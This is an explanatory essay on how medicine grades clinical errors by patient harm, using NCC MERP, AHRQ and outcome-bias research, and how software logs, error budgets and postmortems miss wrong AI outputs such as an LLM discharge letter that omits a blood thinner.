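# Medical AI failures and accountability: why clinical error is judged by patient harm rather than by software logs

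## Errors, harm and logs: what the terms mean

To decide whether something has gone wrong, clinicians and patient-safety staff look at what happened to the patient, while engineers who run software check logs and performance figures to see whether the system met its specification. Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning, including large language models, to inform or carry out part of a patient's care. Both approaches therefore apply to the same event, and their results can differ.

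In a hypothetical case, a hospital admits a 74-year-old man with pneumonia, and doctors also find atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart. They prescribe a lifelong blood thinner to prevent a stroke. When he goes home, a language model in the hospital's record system drafts his discharge summary, the letter from which his family doctor will learn what was found and what to do next. The draft covers the pneumonia well but omits the blood thinner. A busy hospital doctor reads it, sees nothing wrong with what it includes, and signs it. The family doctor renews only the drugs on the list, and seven weeks later the man has a stroke.

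The software recorded all this in one line, which shows that a request arrived at 14:02 and that the model returned 180 words four seconds later, with status 200. In the web standard published by the RFC Editor, 200 means that the request succeeded, regardless of whether the returned text is true or complete. If the model had crashed, the log would have shown an error code, and somebody would have written the letter by hand and might have included the blood thinner.

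Tests of real tools have produced both kinds of failure. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a drafting tool from Epic, a vendor of electronic health records, at a Dutch university hospital. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. In six cases it failed to generate a summary, a fault a system can record by itself. Of the 292 summaries that blinded clinicians rated, 20 scored two or less out of five for completeness, and five of those 20 lacked medication details. A status code would not have distinguished those 20 from the other 272. No patient's care depended on the drafts, because the hospital had switched the tool on only for the study.

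### Error, harm and outcome

Much of the vocabulary comes from *To Err is Human* (2000), a report by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. It defines a medical error as either a failure to carry out a sound plan as intended or the use of a plan that was wrong for its purpose. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical management rather than by the patient's underlying condition, and one that results from an error is called a preventable adverse event. An error does not have to injure anyone to meet the report's definition. The review *What is an error?* (2000) found that the literature also defined errors as failed processes, without any link to later harm.

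Harm means injury to a patient's physical or psychological function, including pain, that arises from care and not from the disease. It is hard to establish whether the stroke meets the last condition. Atrial fibrillation causes strokes, and blood thinners prevent many but not all of them, so whether the letter harmed this man depends on what would have happened if he had kept taking the drug, which nobody can observe. In *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991) handled this difficulty by having physicians grade their confidence that care had caused an injury, and they counted a case only if the average grade was at least four on a six-point scale.

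An omission can also be an error. The doctors planned to continue the drug and the plan failed, so the case meets even the original definition of error. A later Institute of Medicine wording, which Pennsylvania's Patient Safety Authority (2026) uses, explicitly includes omissions both as errors and as possible causes of an adverse event.

A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as death, disability, admission, recovery or symptoms. An outcome can be bad even when care did no harm, so the Institute of Medicine's glossary has a separate entry for "bad outcome", a failure to achieve the intended result of care. A process measure describes what clinicians did, such as the share of diagnoses they got right or notes they completed.

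### What a log holds, and what reviewers count

NIST, the US standards institute, defines a log as a record of the events within an organization's systems and networks. For a clinical AI tool, the log is the automatic record of what the system received, did and returned, and when. Hospitals vary in how much of this they keep. A log may hold the full text of every draft or only times and status codes, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who later has to work out how a blood thinner went missing from a draft.

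An output error is an AI output that reviewers judge wrong or unsafe, regardless of what anyone did with it. In the constructed case, the output error exists at 14:02, and the medical error occurs later, when the hospital sends the signed letter that omits the drug.

Studies of drafting tools mostly count errors in the output, and some also estimate the harm those errors might cause. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed narratives of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. The AI narratives averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' averaged 1.82. The reviewers also scored each error for potential harm from 0 to 7, and the averages were almost identical, at 1.35 for the AI and 1.34 for the physicians. Taken whole, the AI narratives scored higher for potential harm, 0.84 against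 0.36, though both figures are low. The harm scores are informed guesses about patients who had gone home years before, and neither they nor the error counts measure actual harm.

Omission is a typical failing of AI-written clinical records. In a Stanford pilot reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *Stanford Researchers Built AI-Enabled Tool for Hospital Discharge Summaries*, doctors' feedback on 100 AI summaries identified omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and invented content in 2 percent. Newer models show a similar pattern. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for poisoned patients and found 1.45 omissions per record from GPT-5.1 and 1.62 from a DeepSeek model, against 0.68 from physicians, with no significant difference in fabrications. Omissions are also hard to catch on reading because the missing information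 leaves no sentence to check.

### Where error and harm come apart

Because the two definitions are independent, all four combinations occur. The allergy examples in the table are the Institute of Medicine's own, slightly extended.

| | Patient harmed | Patient not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A doctor prescribes an antibiotic without checking the record, which documents an allergy, and the patient reacts. The letter omits the blood thinner, and the omission leads to a stroke. | The letter omits the blood thinner, but a pharmacist notices and the patient never misses a dose. |
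| No error | A patient with no history of allergy reacts to a correctly prescribed antibiotic. | The letter lists every drug, and the patient takes them without ill effect. |

The top right cell contains near misses, which are errors or hazards that somebody caught before they reached or hurt the patient. They are common. In one 631-bed teaching hospital that the Institute of Medicine cites, pharmacists caught and stopped about four prescribing errors in every 1,000 medication orders. The cell also contains errors that nobody caught but that happened to do no harm. If the man goes without his blood thinner for a year and doesn't have a stroke, the letter was still just as wrong, but no one will report it.

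The bottom left cell is larger than an outsider might expect. Leape, Brennan and Laird (1991), working on the same New York hospital records as Brennan and colleagues, identified errors in management behind 58 percent of adverse events. In the other 42 percent, reviewers found an injury from care and no error to go with it. (Some of those may have involved errors that never made it into the record.)

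Patient-safety offices collect reports of events that harmed patients and of events that didn't. Pennsylvania, which has one of the largest safety databases in the world, requires its hospitals to report safety events no matter how minor. Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports for the year. Only 4.0 percent concerned serious events, meaning deaths or unanticipated injuries that required further care. The other 96.0 percent were "incidents", which either never reached the patient or reached the patient without making more care necessary. That ratio depends on the state's reporting rule as well as on what happens in its hospitals, and an incident need not involve an error.

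### Who can see the failure

At least five parties have a stake in the missing blood thinner, and each of them sees a different piece of it.

The developer knows how the tool works but may know almost nothing about what it wrote. In the Dutch hospital that Mehri and colleagues studied, the vendor chose the model and kept the exact wording of its instructions proprietary, while the contract barred outside parties from reading inputs or outputs. That restriction is a sensible way to protect patients' privacy, but it means that a developer in this position could see requests succeed without learning that the tool had omitted a drug.

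The hospital has the chart and the drafts, and it may learn of the stroke if the ambulance brings the man back there. But the Dutch hospital could not replace the model or rewrite the instructions.

The clinician who signs can compare the draft with the chart, and in the version now in routine use there, clinicians must review and edit each text. The family doctor has only the letter. The study's raters reported no invented content, but, like the family doctor, they read without the full patient record, so they could have missed a plausible invention.

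The information a regulator sees depends on whether the product counts as a medical device. Mehri and colleagues explain that the Dutch tool does not count as one under current European rules because it supports documentation, not diagnosis or treatment. In England, AI scribes turn recorded consultations into clinical notes. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 are in use in the National Health Service and that none falls under medical-device regulation. The wrong drug names and diagnoses became known through Healthwatch England, a body that speaks for patients.

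Patients know their own histories, so they are good at spotting invented details. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who agreed to AI transcription and then found a false claim of drug use in her medical letter. A man who has just learned that he has atrial fibrillation is much less likely to notice that a new drug is missing from the list in his letter. If he then has a stroke, he will know about it, but he may have no idea that software drafted the letter.

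The Institute of Medicine distinguishes active errors, which people make at the front line with almost immediate effect, from latent errors, which are faults in design, organization, training or maintenance that can lie dormant for a long time before they lead someone to make a mistake. It would call the signing doctor's mistake an active error, but there may also be a latent error if the drafting tool sometimes leaves out drugs and the hospital gives doctors only two minutes to check each letter.

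### How medicine came to count harm

The practice of counting injuries developed around malpractice law. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, compensates people for injuries, so a mistake that hurts nobody gives little basis for a lawsuit. The California Medical Association did an early large count as part of a study of medical insurance, and found 870 "potentially compensable events" in 20,864 hospital records. Brennan and colleagues then took a random sample from 51 New York hospitals for 1984. They wrote that they had drawn their concepts of adverse event and negligence explicitly from tort law.

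Trained nurses and records analysts screened about 30,000 records and flagged 7,817, of which physicians reviewed 7,743. An injury counted only if it prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. By that definition, care injured 3.7 percent of patients, and negligence caused 27.6 percent of the injuries. The study could not count harmless mistakes and did not try to. The team wrote that its figures reflected "not the amount of negligence, but only its consequences".

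A second review, of 15,000 discharges in Colorado and Utah in 1992, found adverse events in 2.9 percent. In its 1999 report *To Err Is Human*, the Institute of Medicine extrapolated from the two studies to the whole country and estimated that medical error caused 44,000 to 98,000 deaths a year in American hospitals. The upper figure is roughly the product of 33.6 million admissions and three New York rates: 3.7 percent of admissions led to an adverse event, 13.6 percent of adverse events ended in death, and 58 percent of adverse events were due to error. This calculation assumes that errors caused the same share of fatal injuries as of other injuries. It also treats every such death as due to the injury, although Brennan and colleagues had said only that patients died "at least in part" because of it. Some critics, however, thought the estimate was too low because the reviews missed lesser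 injuries and unrecorded errors.

The count depends heavily on how harm is defined. According to *Adverse Events*, an overview by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), 25 percent of hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, were harmed during their stays in October 2018. Better care could have prevented 43 percent of the harm events. The 25 percent figure includes temporary harm and covers mostly older patients, so it does not show that hospitals have become seven times as dangerous since 1984.

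### Two forms of the claim

The idea that medicine judges failure by harm can mean two things. In the strong version, only harm counts, so a failure that injures nobody is not a medical failure, and a log that shows no errors is no defence when a patient has been hurt. In the weaker version, the seriousness of a failure depends on the harm it causes, while errors and logs help people prevent harm and explain it afterwards.

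The strong form has more going for it than the Pennsylvania figures might suggest. Patients come to hospital to get better, and a count of errors treats a misspelt name and a missing blood thinner alike unless somebody also grades them, as hospitals do with a severity index based on the effect on the patient. Reviewers also seem to agree about harm more readily than about fault. When Brennan and colleagues had a second team re-read records, agreement on whether care had injured the patient came to 0.61, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. On negligence it was 0.24. (Negligence is a narrower idea than error, so this is only indirect evidence about errors in general.)

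The same paper also points out that the absence of an adverse event does not necessarily indicate good care, which counts against the strong form. Whether omitting the blood thinner leads to a stroke depends partly on luck, and a hospital that waits for a stroke discovers the problem with its drafting tool only after a patient has been harmed.

Suppose a tool omits the blood thinner from one draft in every 200, and for six months the doctors catch every omission. The system meets all its service targets, which are the levels engineers agreed for measures such as speed and availability, and no patient is harmed. The hospital has nothing to report under the strong form of the claim, but under the weaker form it has had six months of warnings, provided someone kept the drafts.

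## How medicine grades an error by its effect on the patient

To help decide which drug error reports deserve their time, many hospitals sort them into nine categories, lettered A to I, using an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). The body that sets American drug standards convened the council in 1995, with founding members including the FDA and national associations of doctors, nurses and pharmacists. NCC MERP's *Two Decades of Coordinating Medication Safety Efforts* (2015) says the index classifies an error "according to the severity of the outcome", so a reviewer can't assign a category from the prescription alone.

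### The questions behind the letters

Reviewers can use a flowchart of yes-or-no questions from NCC MERP (2001) to assign each report a letter. The first question is whether an actual error occurred. If someone only noticed a hazard, such as two drugs in near-identical boxes on one shelf, the report is graded A. The next question is whether the error reached the patient. If it didn't, the report is graded B. According to a footnote, an error of omission does reach the patient, so a report about a man sent home without his blood thinner is graded above B.

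If the error reached the patient, the reviewer asks whether it did harm. An error that did no harm is a C, or a D if staff had to monitor the patient to confirm there was no harm or step in to prevent it. Temporary harm is an E if the patient needed treatment, and an F if it put the patient in hospital or prolonged a stay. Permanent harm is a G. The error is an H if the patient then needed something like resuscitation or a ventilator to stay alive, and an I if the patient died.

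Later letters usually mean more severe harm, but not always. An error that leaves a patient permanently deaf is graded G, while one that requires resuscitation is graded H, even if the patient walks out of hospital a week later. Averaging the letters or plotting them on a graph may therefore misrepresent the severity of harm.

### One tenfold dose, five endings

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe 2.5 mg of liquid morphine for a frail woman of 81 with a broken rib. A language model drafts the prescription from the doctor's dictated note but writes 25 mg, and the doctor signs it. The table lists five possible outcomes of this error, with the probable grade for each under the scheme of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency.

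| What happens next | NCC MERP | AHRQ | Software log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacist queries the dose and the doctor corrects it. | B | Near miss | 25 mg drafted, status 200 |
| She takes one dose before anyone notices. She is well and needs no checks. | C | Incident, no harm | 25 mg drafted, status 200 |
| She takes one dose, and a nurse watches her breathing all night. It stays normal. | D | Incident, no harm or mild harm | 25 mg drafted, status 200 |
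| She becomes very drowsy, spends two nights in hospital and recovers fully. | F | Incident, mild harm | 25 mg drafted, status 200 |
| She stops breathing overnight and dies. | I | Incident, death | 25 mg drafted, status 200 |

The last column is the same in every row because the tool had finished running before any of these events happened. The difference between the first row and the last depends on how attentive a pharmacist is, or on how well an old woman's kidneys clear morphine.

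Dosing errors of this kind also happen without AI. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* (Cooper, Williams and colleagues, 2018) describes a child with epilepsy whose pharmacy supplied phenobarbital with the wrong strength on the label. The child received five times the prescribed dose, was drowsy for three days and ended up on a ventilator in intensive care. The error would be NCC MERP category H, but it would have been category B if someone had compared the two labels on the bottle in time.

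The AHRQ scheme first separates incidents, which reached the patient, from near misses, which did not, and from unsafe conditions, which only make an event more likely. Staff then use the AHRQ Harm Scale to grade the harm as death, severe, moderate, mild or none. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *What was the extent of harm to the patient?*, a reporting form that follows this scale, has staff judge how impaired they expect the patient to be, "taking the likely effects of treatment into account". Mild harm includes an injury whose only consequences are extra treatment, monitoring or a longer stay.

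The two schemes can rank the same patient quite differently. If paramedics reach the woman in time and breathe for her with a mask and bag, and she recovers completely, her case is an H on the NCC MERP index, one step below death. On the Harm Scale it could be mild. The H records that she nearly died, which a safety team would want to know, while the Harm Scale better reflects how patients end up.

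### Deciding what caused the harm, and whether anyone could have prevented it

Before reviewers can assign a letter from E upwards, they have to decide whether the error contributed to the harm. This can be unclear, for example when an 81-year-old with a broken rib dies of pneumonia. For drug harms, reviewers often use a questionnaire such as the Naranjo algorithm, which asks whether the reaction followed the dose, whether it eased when the patient stopped the drug, and whether something else could explain it. They then have to decide how much certainty to require.

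The schemes differ in how likely it must be that the error caused the harm. Since 2001, the NCC MERP index has covered errors that "may have contributed to or resulted in" harm. The World Health Organization's scale, which Cooper and colleagues reproduce, counts a death only if the incident more likely than not caused it or brought it forward. A reviewer who thinks there is a one in three chance that morphine killed the woman could record category I (death) on the NCC MERP index but could not record a death on the WHO scale.

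Preventability is a separate judgement. NCC MERP, like the Institute of Medicine, ties preventability to error, and by that rule the morphine overdose is an easy case. Many others are harder because the reviewer has to decide what a careful doctor would have foreseen while already knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, gave 191 Dutch doctors written cases with a good ending, a bad ending or none. For a patient with abdominal pain, doctors who read no ending put the chance of a bad outcome at 15 percent on average, compared with 32 percent among those who read the bad ending.

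*IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes a method for finding harm by reviewing samples of hospital records. Griffin and Resar tell reviewers not to judge whether the harm was preventable. They argue that an injury that can't be prevented today may be preventable after the next innovation, and that a hospital can't track its harm rate over the years if the definition keeps changing.

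### How far reviewers agree

Reviewers don't always agree on how to classify an error. *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) describes a study in which 101 users of a national error database each sorted 27 written scenarios with the NCC MERP index. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.61, with a wide confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.81. It rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six because some are hard to tell apart. A third of the participants had only the index, a third also had the flowchart on paper, and a third also had it on a computer. The flowchart made no difference to agreement in either form.

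Errors involving real patients are harder to grade than those in written scenarios. In *Reliability of the assessment of preventable adverse drug events* (2008), five pharmacists and five physicians assessed 30 possible medication errors in hospital patients. Across all ten reviewers, agreement on the letter was only 0.25, and agreement on whether the error had caused harm (E to I) or not (A to D) was 0.36. The pharmacists agreed with one another somewhat more than the physicians did. The researchers suspected that agreement was low because a chart may lack facts that a written scenario would supply. They recommended that pharmacists and physicians settle each case together.

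Raters also disagree when they use the AHRQ scale. *The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) surveyed hospital safety managers and reported agreement (kappa) of 0.51 for one version of the scale and 0.47 for its successor. In three of nine scenarios, fewer than 60 percent of managers chose the same grade, and with the newer version they had difficulty distinguishing moderate harm from the levels next to it. The labels can also mislead. NHS England's *NRLS Degree of harm FAQs* (2019) told hospitals never to describe "no harm" as "negligible", because staff used that word both for events that had hurt someone and for events that hadn't.

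If a hospital reports that one AI tool's errors were mostly category E and another's were mostly category F, the difference may come from who graded them. Graders are more consistent in judging whether an error caused any harm, but only slightly more so when they work from real charts.

### Reasons to grade by harm anyway

Griffin and Resar start from the premise that safety work is meant to reduce injury. Many errors injure nobody, so a falling error count does not necessarily mean that patients are safer. They also expected that focusing on harm would lead clinicians and managers to examine the system thoroughly instead of blaming individuals. The experiments on outcome bias count against that expectation.

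Grading by harm also puts injuries with different causes on the same scale. Griffin and Resar took categories E to I and dropped the word "error" from them, so that reviewers could apply them to any injury from care. An infected wound, a fall and a morphine overdose all fall in category F if each keeps a patient in hospital for two extra days. A hospital can then compare how many people are hurt by its drafting tool and by slips on wet floors, which it could not do by counting software faults.

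The scale has gaps, however, and one matters a great deal for AI. Griffin and Resar's method leaves out harm from omissions as far as possible. In their illustration, a brain bleed caused by a blood thinner counts, but a stroke caused by poorly treated high blood pressure does not. The man whose letter left out the blood thinner would not count either. Omission is a typical failing of AI-written records, so a hospital relying on this method alone would miss much of the harm these tools are likely to do. Their definition also covers only physical injury. Cooper and colleagues include psychological harm, and give an example of moderate harm in which a doctor prescribed amoxicillin to a patient with a known penicillin allergy. Someone corrected the mistake, but the patient lost trust in doctors and was extremely anxious about taking the replacement.

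The most practical argument for grading errors by harm is that investigators have limited time. When Cooper and colleagues wrote, staff in England and Wales were filing about 100,000 incident reports a month, far more than anyone could investigate individually. They report international agreement that deaths and other severe consequences should take priority. This rule is crude, but few relatives would accept one that put a misfiled form ahead of a death, and a hospital with only a few investigators needs some way to choose.

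### Outcome bias and luck

The doctor who signed for 25 mg did the same thing in all five rows of the table. The doctor may face an inquiry if the woman dies, but if the pharmacist phones about the dose, the doctor thanks them and soon forgets it. Psychologists use the term "outcome bias" for letting a decision's result affect how people judge its quality, even though they already know everything relevant that the decision-maker knew.

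Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate decisions from -3 to 3, including a physician's decision to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8 percent of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and -0.05 when the patient died. The sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. They found a larger gap, with an average rating of 1.81 when the patient lived and 0.45 when the patient died.

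Experienced doctors also judge the same care more harshly when the patient fares worse. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) had 112 anaesthetists review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Plaum and colleagues found that 88 percent of doctors rated the care of a patient with abdominal pain as adequate when the outcome was good, but only 44 percent did when it was bad.

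A bad outcome for the patient can also turn a trainee's pass into a fail. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors to mark trainee family doctors who had settled on one diagnosis without considering another. In one case, the trainee assumed pneumonia and never considered a clot in the lung. The average mark across such cases was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, which is below the Dutch pass mark of 6.

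In one of the four cases that Plaum and colleagues used, the care was excellent, and the outcome made no difference to the ratings. Outcome bias seems to affect ratings when the care is open to criticism, as signing off on a tenfold overdose certainly is.

Defenders of harm grading can fairly reply that the grade "I" describes what happened to the woman and is not a judgment of the doctor. Outcomes can also be legitimate evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result may reveal something about what the decision-maker knew when the person judging the decision has no better information, and that a run of results teaches people about the odds in similar cases. People can learn far more about whether a drafting tool is safe from the results of ten thousand of its prescriptions than from a single death.

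### Just culture

Hospitals have also tried to separate the grading of an error from the judgment of the person who made it. Just culture is the principle that managers should judge staff by what they did and what they could reasonably have known, whatever the result. NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) turns this principle into a procedure. Managers may use the tool only when a review of the whole system is under way or complete and has begun to raise concerns about one person's actions. They then apply a substitution test, in which they consider whether colleagues in the same peer group would have acted the same way. If most doctors on that ward, with that many drafts to sign, would also have missed a decimal point, disciplining one of them leaves the next patient in the same danger. NCC MERP also opposes criminal prosecution for honest mistakes, because fear of prosecution deters people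 from reporting errors.

It is less certain that the principle holds when a patient dies. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) gave 212 people three invented incidents, one of them a wrong dose, each with the findings of an investigation. They kept the events the same and varied the outcome for the patient. Among healthcare staff, 12.7 percent chose at least one punitive recommendation when the patient suffered little or no harm, and 25.4 percent did when the patient died. Among safety experts, the figures were 14.6 and 24.4 percent, though with only 41 experts that is a difference of four people. The average rating of staff responsibility rose much less, from 2.99 to 3.25 out of 5.

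The participants also thought it more important to investigate when the patient had died. Lea and colleagues argue that the three versions of each incident offered the same opportunity to learn, and that laws requiring an investigation only after serious harm build outcome bias into policy. This is the best argument against letting the grade decide what gets investigated, and it applies especially to software, because the tool that wrote 25 mg will process similar notes again, whatever grade the first error received.

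### Harm that comes too rarely or too late

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool makes a tenfold error in one of every 2,000 prescriptions, pharmacists catch 95 percent of these errors, and one in ten of the rest injures someone. In 400,000 prescriptions there will be 200 tenfold errors, of which ten reach a patient and one does harm. A hospital that looks only at categories E to I has one case, and will probably blame a tired doctor. If it also records errors in categories B, C and D, it has all 200, enough to notice that the tool makes mistakes with, say, doses that contain a decimal point.

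The lower categories work only if people report events that hurt nobody, and a high count of category B errors may just mean that the pharmacists are alert. NCC MERP itself sees no value in comparing hospitals' medication error rates, because hospitals have different patients and differ in how they define and detect errors.

A second remedy is to rate what an error could have done. NHS England lets hospitals record this risk grading if they keep it in a separate field from the actual harm. The morphine draft that the pharmacist stopped would then have two entries, no harm and a risk of death. The second entry is a guess, and almost any morphine error could kill somebody, so risk gradings normally weigh the likelihood of harm as well as its severity.

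Delayed harm is harder to grade because staff usually file a report within days, when nobody yet knows how the patient will fare. Of the 21 grading schemes that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, only eight allowed for an uncertain outcome. Their own scheme has a category for reports with too little detail, and if some harm is clear but its full extent isn't, graders are to record the least severe harm that is evident. The problem is worse for ambulance crews because they hand patients over within the hour. The index in *Application of the emergency medical services trigger tool to measure adverse events* therefore widens category C to include errors that might have led to harm after the crew had left.

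A grade reflects only the harm known when it was assigned. If a nurse had noticed and reported the missing blood thinner two weeks after the man went home, the correct grade would have been C. After his stroke in week seven, it would be at least F, provided the reviewer accepted that the missed drug might have contributed. But someone would have to reopen the report to change the grade, and the doctors treating the stroke may not know the report exists.

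## What software logs record and how engineers judge a failure

A harm grade depends on somebody noticing an injury, connecting it to a piece of care and filing a report. Software, by contrast, automatically adds a line to its log for every request. Engineers count and time those lines to produce metrics, such as the number of requests per minute or the percentage of requests that fail, and put the most important metrics on a dashboard. If a metric crosses a set limit, the monitoring software sends an alert.

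Much of modern practice comes from methods published by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Google's *Introduction* to the subject sorts monitoring output by how soon a person has to act. Alerts need action immediately, and tickets within a few days. Logs are the least urgent. Google expects that nobody will read them "unless something else prompts them to do so", and in a hospital that prompt is often a complaint or an injury.

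Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* advises teams that can measure only four things to choose latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how close the system is to capacity). Latency, traffic and saturation do not measure whether a discharge letter is right.

### Targets and error budgets

A service level objective is a target for a metric, such as a service being available 99.9 percent of the time. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) explains that these objectives measure reliability from the users' point of view, and that the downtime they permit is the error budget. Over thirty days, a 99.9 percent target allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, a 99.99 percent target allows 4.3 minutes, and a 99.999 percent target allows about 26 seconds. Teams can also count requests instead of minutes, and a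 99.9 percent target then allows ten failures in 10,000.

Teams may spend the error budget as they like. If they have plenty left, they can risk launching a new feature, and if they have used it up, they may have to stop releases for the rest of the quarter. Google describes an outage as "an expected part of the process of innovation". A hospital's safety policy would be unlikely to describe a failure that way.

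Google's engineers call 100 percent "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", but name pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. They argue that users can't tell 100 percent from 99.999 percent because their own laptops, Wi-Fi and power supply fail far more often. Users can also try again when a web page doesn't load, but trying again doesn't help much when a pacemaker has stopped.

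An outage of an AI drafting tool is more like an outage of a web page. If the tool is down for 43 minutes, doctors write the letters themselves. A false statement in a draft is different, because the doctor who receives it may not know there is anything to retry.

### Severity, releases and postmortems

Many software companies give each incident a severity level, often starting at SEV1 for the worst. Definitions vary, but they usually depend on how many customers the fault affects and whether those customers can still get their work done. A total outage of the drafting tool might be a SEV1 even if no patient was worse off. One letter without a blood thinner would probably count as a minor bug, since the tool was working for everybody else. (Medical software standards classify defects by the harm they could do.)

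Google attributes roughly 70 percent of outages to changes in a live system, so its teams release changes in stages. They might send 1 percent of requests to a new version and watch the metrics before sending more. If something goes wrong, they roll back to the previous version. Staged release would suit clinical AI well because it limits how many patients a bad version can affect. However, the team will stop a release only if the fault shows up in something it measures, and after a rollback somebody still has to find and correct the letters that doctors have already signed and sent.

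After a significant incident, engineers write a postmortem, an account of what happened, why, and what they will change. Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to agree on the triggers in advance, and lists the common ones:

- downtime or degradation that users can see, beyond a set threshold
- any loss of data
- intervention by the engineer on call, such as rolling back a release
- a problem that takes too long to resolve
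- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem first

Anyone with a stake in the event can also ask for a postmortem, even if nobody was hurt. This is an advantage over rules that require an investigation only after serious harm.

A second Google chapter titled *Postmortem Culture*, from a later book, shows what postmortems can achieve. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers, and when one step failed they ran the process again. By then the list of machines to wipe was empty, and a bug made the software treat that as an instruction to wipe every machine of that type. Within minutes it had erased their disks worldwide. Very few users noticed, because their traffic went to Google's main data centres with only a slight delay. Google still spent weeks checking its automation, and a similar incident three years later did far less damage.

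Google's postmortems are also blameless, an approach the company traces to healthcare and aviation. Engineers write them on the assumption that people acted sensibly on the information they had. Google criticises one badly written postmortem for proposing to "make humans less error-prone", because changing systems is more reliable than changing people. A hospital that responds to the missing blood thinner by telling doctors to read more carefully makes the same mistake.

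The missing blood thinner probably would not trigger a postmortem. The service stayed up, the system lost no data, and nobody rolled anything back. The monitoring missed the omission, so the last trigger could apply, but only after someone outside the software team discovered the problem and told the team.

### What a clinical AI log can hold

Computer systems have long had a standard way of recording events, called syslog, but medicine has no widely adopted equivalent for AI. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called MedLog, which creates a record each time a model runs. The table applies MedLog's nine fields to the discharge letter.

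| Field | What it could hold for the letter |
|---|---|
| Header | The time (14:02), the server and an event number |
| Model | The model's name and exact version |
| User | The doctor, and the program that passed on the request |
| Target | The patient's record number |
| Inputs | The instructions and hospital notes that the model received |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Reasoning text, retrieved passages, confidence scores |
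| Outputs | The 180-word draft |
| Outcomes | Whether the doctor accepted, edited or discarded the draft, and what happened to the patient |
| Feedback | The doctor's rating or comments |

The software can fill in most of these fields within seconds. Outcomes are harder to record because they may come weeks later and end up in another system. If a different hospital treats the man's stroke, somebody must connect its records to the letter. Noori and colleagues suggest recording how strong each link is and argue that even incomplete links are useful.

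Full records also contain much private information about both patients and clinicians, so MedLog lets hospitals store references to the clinical data instead of copies.

### Ten thousand summaries

Suppose an AI tool writes 10,000 summaries in a day. Every request succeeds and every summary arrives within five seconds, but 1 percent of the summaries contain a false statement. The dashboard shows no failures and the error budget is untouched, even though 100 summaries are wrong. If the team counted those as failures, a 99.9 percent target would allow only ten.

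Google's engineers count a success response with the wrong content as an error, and they warn that only end-to-end tests, which check what the user receives, can detect it. Such tests work well when engineers know the right answer in advance, but nobody has the right answer for a summary of a real patient's stay until a clinician has gone through the chart.

The hospital therefore has to check a sample. If 1 percent of notes contain a false statement, clinicians who check 50 notes at random have about a 60 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 50) of finding nothing wrong. They would have to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false statement. These figures assume that they recognise every false statement, but a made-up normal blood pressure looks the same as a measured one. To find omissions, they have to look in the chart for anything that the note should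 have included.

Risk scores can also mislead. Noori and colleagues used MedLog to monitor BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average risk score was 0.18 when the last lactate test, a blood test used to detect circulatory failure, was less than two hours old, and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor might think a patient with a falling score was improving when the score had fallen only because the patient had no recent lactate test.

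Each of those records would have looked fine on its own. The team found the fault by comparing the scores with what later happened to the patients. Earlier testing on stored data left out the moments when measurements were missing, so it found only a minor effect.

### What people did with the output

A log may record that a doctor signed a draft after 11 seconds without changing a word. That suggests the doctor didn't read it closely, but 11 seconds might be enough for a short letter about a familiar patient.

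Noori and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model used wearable sensors to predict the course of tetanus in 15 patients. The log marked an alert as "handled" if a clinician at the bedside interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts for the sickest patients. They may have been tired of alerts, which would be a safety problem, or they may already have known that the patient was getting worse, which would make ignoring the alert reasonable.

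In Bern, clinicians ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74 percent of circulatory alarms, compared with 60 percent of randomly chosen periods. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or the doctors may have independently noticed the deterioration that triggered the alarms.

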